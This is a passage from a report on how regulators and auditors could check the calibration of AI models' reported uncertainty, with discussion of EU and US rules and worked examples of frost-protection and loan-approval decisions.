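People can catch mistakes in individual cases when they know something the model doesn't. A doctor may have examined the patient, and a depot manager may have heard that a builder has postponed a project. Marusich and colleagues gave people and the AI the same information, which probably helps explain why so few people did better than the AI. None of these experiments followed experienced professionals who had information of their own and got regular feedback over months, so such people might do better. But a doctor who correctly overrules one diagnosis learns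 almost nothing about whether the diagnoses the model scores at 90 percent are right nine times out of ten.

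## What current rules require and what an audit would need to include

The EU's AI Act and US banking guidance both call for checks that a model performs well, but neither explicitly calls for checking its reported uncertainty. The stricter rules described earlier cover particular figures, such as banks' VaR and the reserves on European power grids. An audit of AI uncertainty would have to go beyond what most companies are now required to do.

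### The EU AI Act

The Act sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include software for university admissions and for judging whether a person can repay a loan. Software that sets a depot's stock levels would normally fall outside that category. The accuracy rule, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires the provider (the company that develops the system) to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy and to declare that level and the metrics used in the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* lists what else the instructions must contain, such as the system's limitations and, "when appropriate", its performance for particular groups of people.

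Neither article mentions calibration, so a provider could declare that 90 percent of its model's predictions are right without testing the confidence scores. A regulator might still read the duty more broadly, because Article 13 also requires, "where applicable", information that lets users interpret the system's output. To interpret a confidence score properly, users need to know how often predictions with that score are right.

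Technical standards may settle the question. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes a gap between the legal terms in Article 15 and those used in machine-learning research. The EU has asked its standards bodies to fill in the details, and a company that follows a published standard is presumed to comply with the law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, those bodies had published only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. If the accuracy standard leaves out calibration, most providers will have little legal reason to test it.

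The high-risk rules are also not yet in force. EU lawmakers postponed them in 2026, partly because the standards were late. They will apply to lending and most other listed uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

The European Commission's *Article 43* explains that the provider checks its own compliance for most of the listed uses, including lending. National authorities can investigate later, but no outsider has to examine the model before it goes on sale. VDE, a German engineering association, notes that a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment unless the provider planned and documented it in advance. An update that changed only the confidence scores might not count as substantial, since accuracy would not change.

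Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to limit feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A credit model that retrains only on the loans it approved seems to create such a loop, so this duty might lead a lender to collect some of the missing outcomes for refused loans.

### US guidance

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance on testing AI, and its recent work on uncertainty concerns test scores. In *New Report*, NIST warns that the usual ways of reporting benchmark results may not quantify uncertainty accurately. The report it announces, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), separates the sources of variation in language models' scores and estimates how difficult each question is. NIST has also drafted a guide to running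 benchmarks, which it introduced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The news site ExecutiveGov reports that the draft recommends giving a confidence interval or standard error with each score.

Those intervals describe how precisely the tester has measured a model's accuracy. If a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, the 95 percent interval for its accuracy is about 77.5 to 82.5 percent. The interval would be the same even if the model had claimed 99 percent confidence in every answer.

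US bank regulators replaced their main guidance on models in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends "outcomes analysis", in which a bank compares a model's outputs with what happened and judges the results against the model's purpose. A credit model's output is often a probability of default, so a bank could reasonably treat calibration as part of this analysis, but the guidance doesn't mention calibration by name. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, although they can act against unsafe practices.

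The guidance's definition of a model may also leave out the decision rule, because it excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A rule that sends every application below 80 percent confidence to a reviewer probably fits that exclusion. A bank could then validate its credit model thoroughly without checking how many applicants would be treated differently if the scores were slightly wrong. But the guidance also warns that misusing a sound model can be risky, which a careful bank might take as a reason to examine the cutoff too.

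Regulators said more about uncertainty in the 2011 guidance they have since replaced. The copy published by the deposit insurer FDIC (2024) suggests reporting a range of outputs to avoid false precision. It also warns that choosing an extreme point on a forecast distribution may not be cautious if the distribution is wrong. Relying on a high quantile from a model that nobody has calibrated carries the same problem. Neither passage appears in the 2026 text. The older guidance also recommends testing how small changes in inputs affect a model's outputs, and observes that users rarely challenge a result that benefits them.

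The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that it plans to ask for information about banks' use of both. In the same bulletin, it withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

In November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued a framework for its examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title uses the US government's new name for AI. The framework covers credit decisions, and its sixteen components include testing, performance monitoring and independent challenge (OCC, 2026). Examiners may look for more independent validation where a failure would do more harm. But the framework creates no supervisory expectations for banks, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory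 Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

### Clinical prediction studies

TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for papers about clinical prediction models, calls for authors to specify how they measured performance. Its examples are discrimination (how well the model separates patients who have a condition from those who don't), calibration, and clinical utility (whether acting on the predictions would help patients). It also calls for results for important subgroups. But the checklist applies to research papers, and a hospital can buy software that no such paper describes.

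In 2019, Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed 71 studies that compared machine learning with logistic regression, an older statistical method, for clinical prediction. Of these, 56 (79 percent) did not address calibration. The review predates the checklist and covers only published research, so it can't show how often software suppliers now report calibration to their customers.

### The parts of an audit

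A full audit of reported uncertainty would combine checks that some fields already carry out with others that are still proposals:

| Part of the audit | A failure it would catch | Status |
|---|---|---|
| List of every decision that uses the reported uncertainty | A later step that quietly raises California's reserve above the published percentile | Proposal, though banks commonly list their models |
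| Forecasts stored when issued | A supplier recalculating old forecasts after the outcomes are known | Established in weather forecasting |
| Decisions rerun with the widths changed | A small error in width that reverses many decisions | Proposal, based on ordinary sensitivity analysis |
| Calibration by level of uncertainty and by affected group | Errors that cancel in the average | By level, established in weather forecasting; by group, used in research |
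| Sharpness compared with a simple baseline | Calibrated forecasts that hide useful detail | Established at ECMWF |
| Enough outcomes, including some for refused cases | Excessive uncertainty about people whom a lender never approves | Proposal as a routine requirement |
| Review of any model change that moves reported risk | A new model that halves VaR, as at JPMorgan | Recommended by the Senate subcommittee; Basel requires a backtest before approval |
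| Proof that the audited model is the one in use | A company showing the auditor a different model | Tested in research |
| Auditor with access and no stake in the result | Staff accepting a convenient number | Partly established in banking and on California's grid |

To list the decisions, an auditor should trace the reported width through the software instead of relying on managers to remember every use. A width may affect a decision indirectly, for example by determining how much weight one forecast gets when the software combines several. The list should also include settings that ignore the width, such as a fixed number of days of stock, because someone could change them later.

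For each case, the company should archive the time, the model version, the inputs, the full forecast distribution, the settings of the decision rule, the final action and the outcome. If the confidence score comes from a language model, the record should include the exact wording of the request, since rewording it can change the score. It should also show when a person overruled the software. Article 13 of the EU rules will help because it requires providers to describe any mechanisms for collecting and storing a system's logs.

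### Rerunning decisions with different widths

An auditor can measure how much a company's decisions depend on the reported variance without waiting for any outcomes. The test has four steps:

1. Take a sample of archived forecasts and run them through the decision rule unchanged. If the rule doesn't reproduce the original decisions, the archive is missing something.
2. Keep every mean fixed and multiply every standard deviation by a chosen factor, such as 0.5, 0.8, 1.25 or 2.
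3. Run the rule again and count the decisions that change, in each direction and for each affected group.
4. Estimate what those changes would cost.

Suppose the fruit grower from the earlier example has an archive of 1,000 nights. The forecast minimums average 4°C and have a standard deviation of 3 degrees from night to night, and each forecast reports a standard deviation of 1 degree. The grower still heats when the probability of frost exceeds 10 percent:

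| Reported standard deviation multiplied by | Nights with heating | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 131 | 51 |
| 0.8 | 161 | 21 |
| 1 | 182 | – |
| 1.25 | 212 | 30 |
| 2 | 316 | 134 |

If 1 degree is the right figure, overstating it by 25 percent wastes about £730 over the 1,000 nights, and doubling it wastes about £8,900. The larger error changes 4.5 times as many decisions but wastes 12 times as much money, because the first decisions to change are near the threshold, where heating and not heating cost almost the same. An auditor who reported only the number of changed decisions would make small errors look more serious than they are.

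The test needs adjusting for other decision rules. At a depot, a change in width alters nearly every order at least slightly, so the auditor should report changes in quantity and cost instead of counting changed orders. When several regions share a fixed supply, doubling all the standard deviations can leave every allocation the same, as in the health agency example, so the auditor should change one region's widths at a time.

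Yes-or-no predictions are harder to adjust because the probability fixes the variance. If the probability of default is *p*, the variance is *p*(1 - *p*), so an auditor cannot change the variance without changing the probability. The auditor can instead keep the predicted answer fixed and change the model's confidence in it, commonly by multiplying the logarithm of the odds by a factor. At 80 percent confidence, the odds are 4 to 1. Multiplying their logarithm by 1.25 raises the confidence to 85 percent, and dividing it by 1.25 lowers the confidence to 75 percent.

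None of this shows whether the reported uncertainty is wrong. But if a calibration test finds that a model overstates its standard deviations by 10 percent, the auditor can divide them by 1.1 and see which decisions the company would have made with the corrected figures. The California monitor did something similar when it recalculated the grid's reserve requirements with the correct forecast errors. Applying the test routinely to AI systems, before anyone has found a fault, would be new.

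### A lender that passes an accuracy audit

Suppose a model predicts that 10,000 loan applicants will all repay. The lender approves an application automatically if the model's confidence is at least 80 percent and sends it to manual review if not. An updated version of the model gives every self-employed applicant a score of 70 percent. To begin with, assume that the auditor somehow knows who would have repaid:

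| Applicants | Reported confidence | Number | Would have repaid | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 95% | 7,400 | 7,030 (95%) | Approve |
| Employed | 70% | 2,000 | 1,400 (70%) | Review |
| Self-employed | 70% | 600 | 540 (90%) | Review |

The model is correct for 89.7 percent of all applicants and 90 percent of the self-employed, so it passes an accuracy audit even if the auditor checks each group separately. The lender could publish these figures as evidence of equal treatment.

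A simple calibration test might miss the problem too. Among all 2,600 people with a score of 70 percent, 74.6 percent would have repaid. That 4.6-point gap is too large to be chance, but an auditor who allows 5 points would accept it. Testing the groups separately shows that scores are exactly right for employed applicants and 20 points too low for self-employed applicants. With 600 self-employed applicants, the 20-point gap is more than ten standard errors, so it would be convincing even if the auditor had tested dozens of other groups.

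The auditor could find the same fault by running the old version of the model on the same applications, without any repayment records. Suppose the old version scored 480 of the self-employed applicants at 95 percent and the other 120 at 70 percent, and both scores were well calibrated. The update raised the group's review rate from 20 percent to 100 percent, while the rate for employed applicants stayed at 21 percent. If a quarter of the 480 applicants newly sent to review give up during it, the lender loses 120 self-employed applicants without formally refusing anyone.

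When rerunning the decisions, the auditor should test the particular errors that the calibration results reveal, as well as changing every score by the same factor. Here, making the model 25 percent more or less confident, on the logarithmic scale described above, moves nobody across the 80 percent cutoff, but correcting only the self-employed applicants' scores, from 70 percent to the observed 90 percent, moves all 600. The figure of 600 slightly overstates the harm, since the old model would have sent 120 of these applicants to review for good reason.

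Checking calibration by group can also miss the problem. Suppose the cutoff were 92 percent and the new model gave all 600 self-employed applicants a score of 90 percent. The score would match the group's repayment rate, but they would all still go to review. As with the vendor who hid the volatile weeks, the auditor would need to compare the model's forecast with a better-informed one. The old model's Brier score for this group would be 0.08, and the new model's would be slightly worse at 0.09.

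In reality, some applicants withdrew and the reviewers refused others, so the auditor would not know whether they would have repaid. To find out, the lender would need to approve some of the self-employed applicants at random, whatever the reviewers thought. About 35 of these loans would be enough to distinguish a repayment rate of 70 percent from one of 90 percent, by the same standard of detection as for the depots. Ten or eleven borrowers would default if the model's scores were right, and three or four if the scores were too low. Defaults would hurt the borrowers as well as the lender, so the lender should keep these loans small.

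The auditor must also check that the lender didn't hand over the old model and keep using the new one. The auditor can do this easily by picking archived decisions at random and rerunning them on the model the lender supplied. The two versions give different scores to 480 of the 10,000 applicants, so a sample of 100 cases has a 99 percent chance of including at least one mismatch. This works only if the lender can't edit the archive. An outside company could hold it, or the lender could state the score in its letter to each applicant. If a model's output varies from run to run, as a language model's often does, the auditor also has to allow for small differences.

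The low scores may be accidental. For example, the supplier may have added a cautious adjustment and forgotten about it. The auditor should report the gap and its effect on decisions, then ask the supplier for the change records.

### Cost and confidentiality

Companies already complain that the rules require too much. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the AI Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments were largely cosmetic and mainly provided more time. Requiring uncertainty audits would add to the burden, and smaller companies would find them hardest to afford.

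The auditor can limit the expense by starting with the cheapest checks. Listing the decisions, changing the widths and comparing two versions of a model take staff and computing time, but don't require collecting new outcomes. If even large changes in width have little effect on decisions or costs, the audit can reasonably stop there. The Federal Reserve's guidance similarly recommends closer oversight of the models that matter most to a bank. For a small shop whose forecasts affect only its own shelves, a full audit could easily cost more than the errors it would find.

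Suppliers may object that an audit would expose their trade secrets. The Federal Reserve accepts that a bank may never receive the code or data behind a purchased model, but still recommends that the bank analyse outcomes. Calibration tests need only the stored forecasts and the outcomes. To rerun the decisions, the auditor needs the decision rule, which the customer often controls. To compare model versions, the auditor needs permission to send cases to both, but doesn't need to see how either works. If a supplier refuses that permission, it could use the cryptographic proof described earlier, provided the model is small.

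Some faults are hard to explain without more access, which is why California's monitor had to rebuild the supplier's regression. For example, an outside test could show that a credit model's scores for self-employed people are too low without showing why. A contract could give the auditor access to the model's internal records only after the model fails an outside test.

Protecting applicants' privacy can be harder than protecting the supplier's secrets. Lenders often don't record characteristics such as ethnicity, and in some places they aren't allowed to ask. The auditor then can't directly test calibration for groups defined by those characteristics. A separate voluntary survey could collect this information for the auditor alone, but the people who respond may not be typical. The auditor could instead estimate ethnicity from names and addresses, but this misclassifies some people, which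 tends to make real differences between groups look smaller.

### Scarce outcomes and tuning to the test

Some outcomes are not known for years. A lender can use several missed payments within twelve months as an early sign of default, but this measure misses borrowers who get into trouble later. The auditor should check the measure against older loans whose final results are known.

Other outcomes are too rare for any realistic archive to contain enough of them. Satellite operators act on collision probabilities of 1 in 10,000, which nobody can verify by counting collisions. The auditor can still test the tracking errors used in the calculation and check how many manoeuvres would change if those errors were larger or smaller. For the collision probability itself, "untested" would be a more accurate verdict than "passed". A rule that allowed only a pass or a fail would encourage auditors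 to hide that the probability was untested.

Developers can also tune their models to any published test. A supplier that knows which groups the auditor will examine can correct the scores for those groups and neglect the rest. Similarly, developers can pass the spread-error test by adding random noise to a weather ensemble.

The auditor can make manipulation harder by publishing the measures and tolerances but choosing the cases and groups only after the supplier has committed to a model. The Basel backtest is similar in that a bank can know how supervisors will count breaches but not what the market will do next. Fresh cases help for the same reason. Using a proper scoring rule and a comparison model also leaves less room for manipulation than checking calibration alone.

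If the auditor keeps secret which groups it will examine, a supplier that fails on one of them may fairly ask why that group was chosen. An auditor who searches enough groups will eventually find a gap by chance, so it is sensible to treat the first failure as a reason to look again, and to penalise the supplier only if the same gap appears in a second set of cases.
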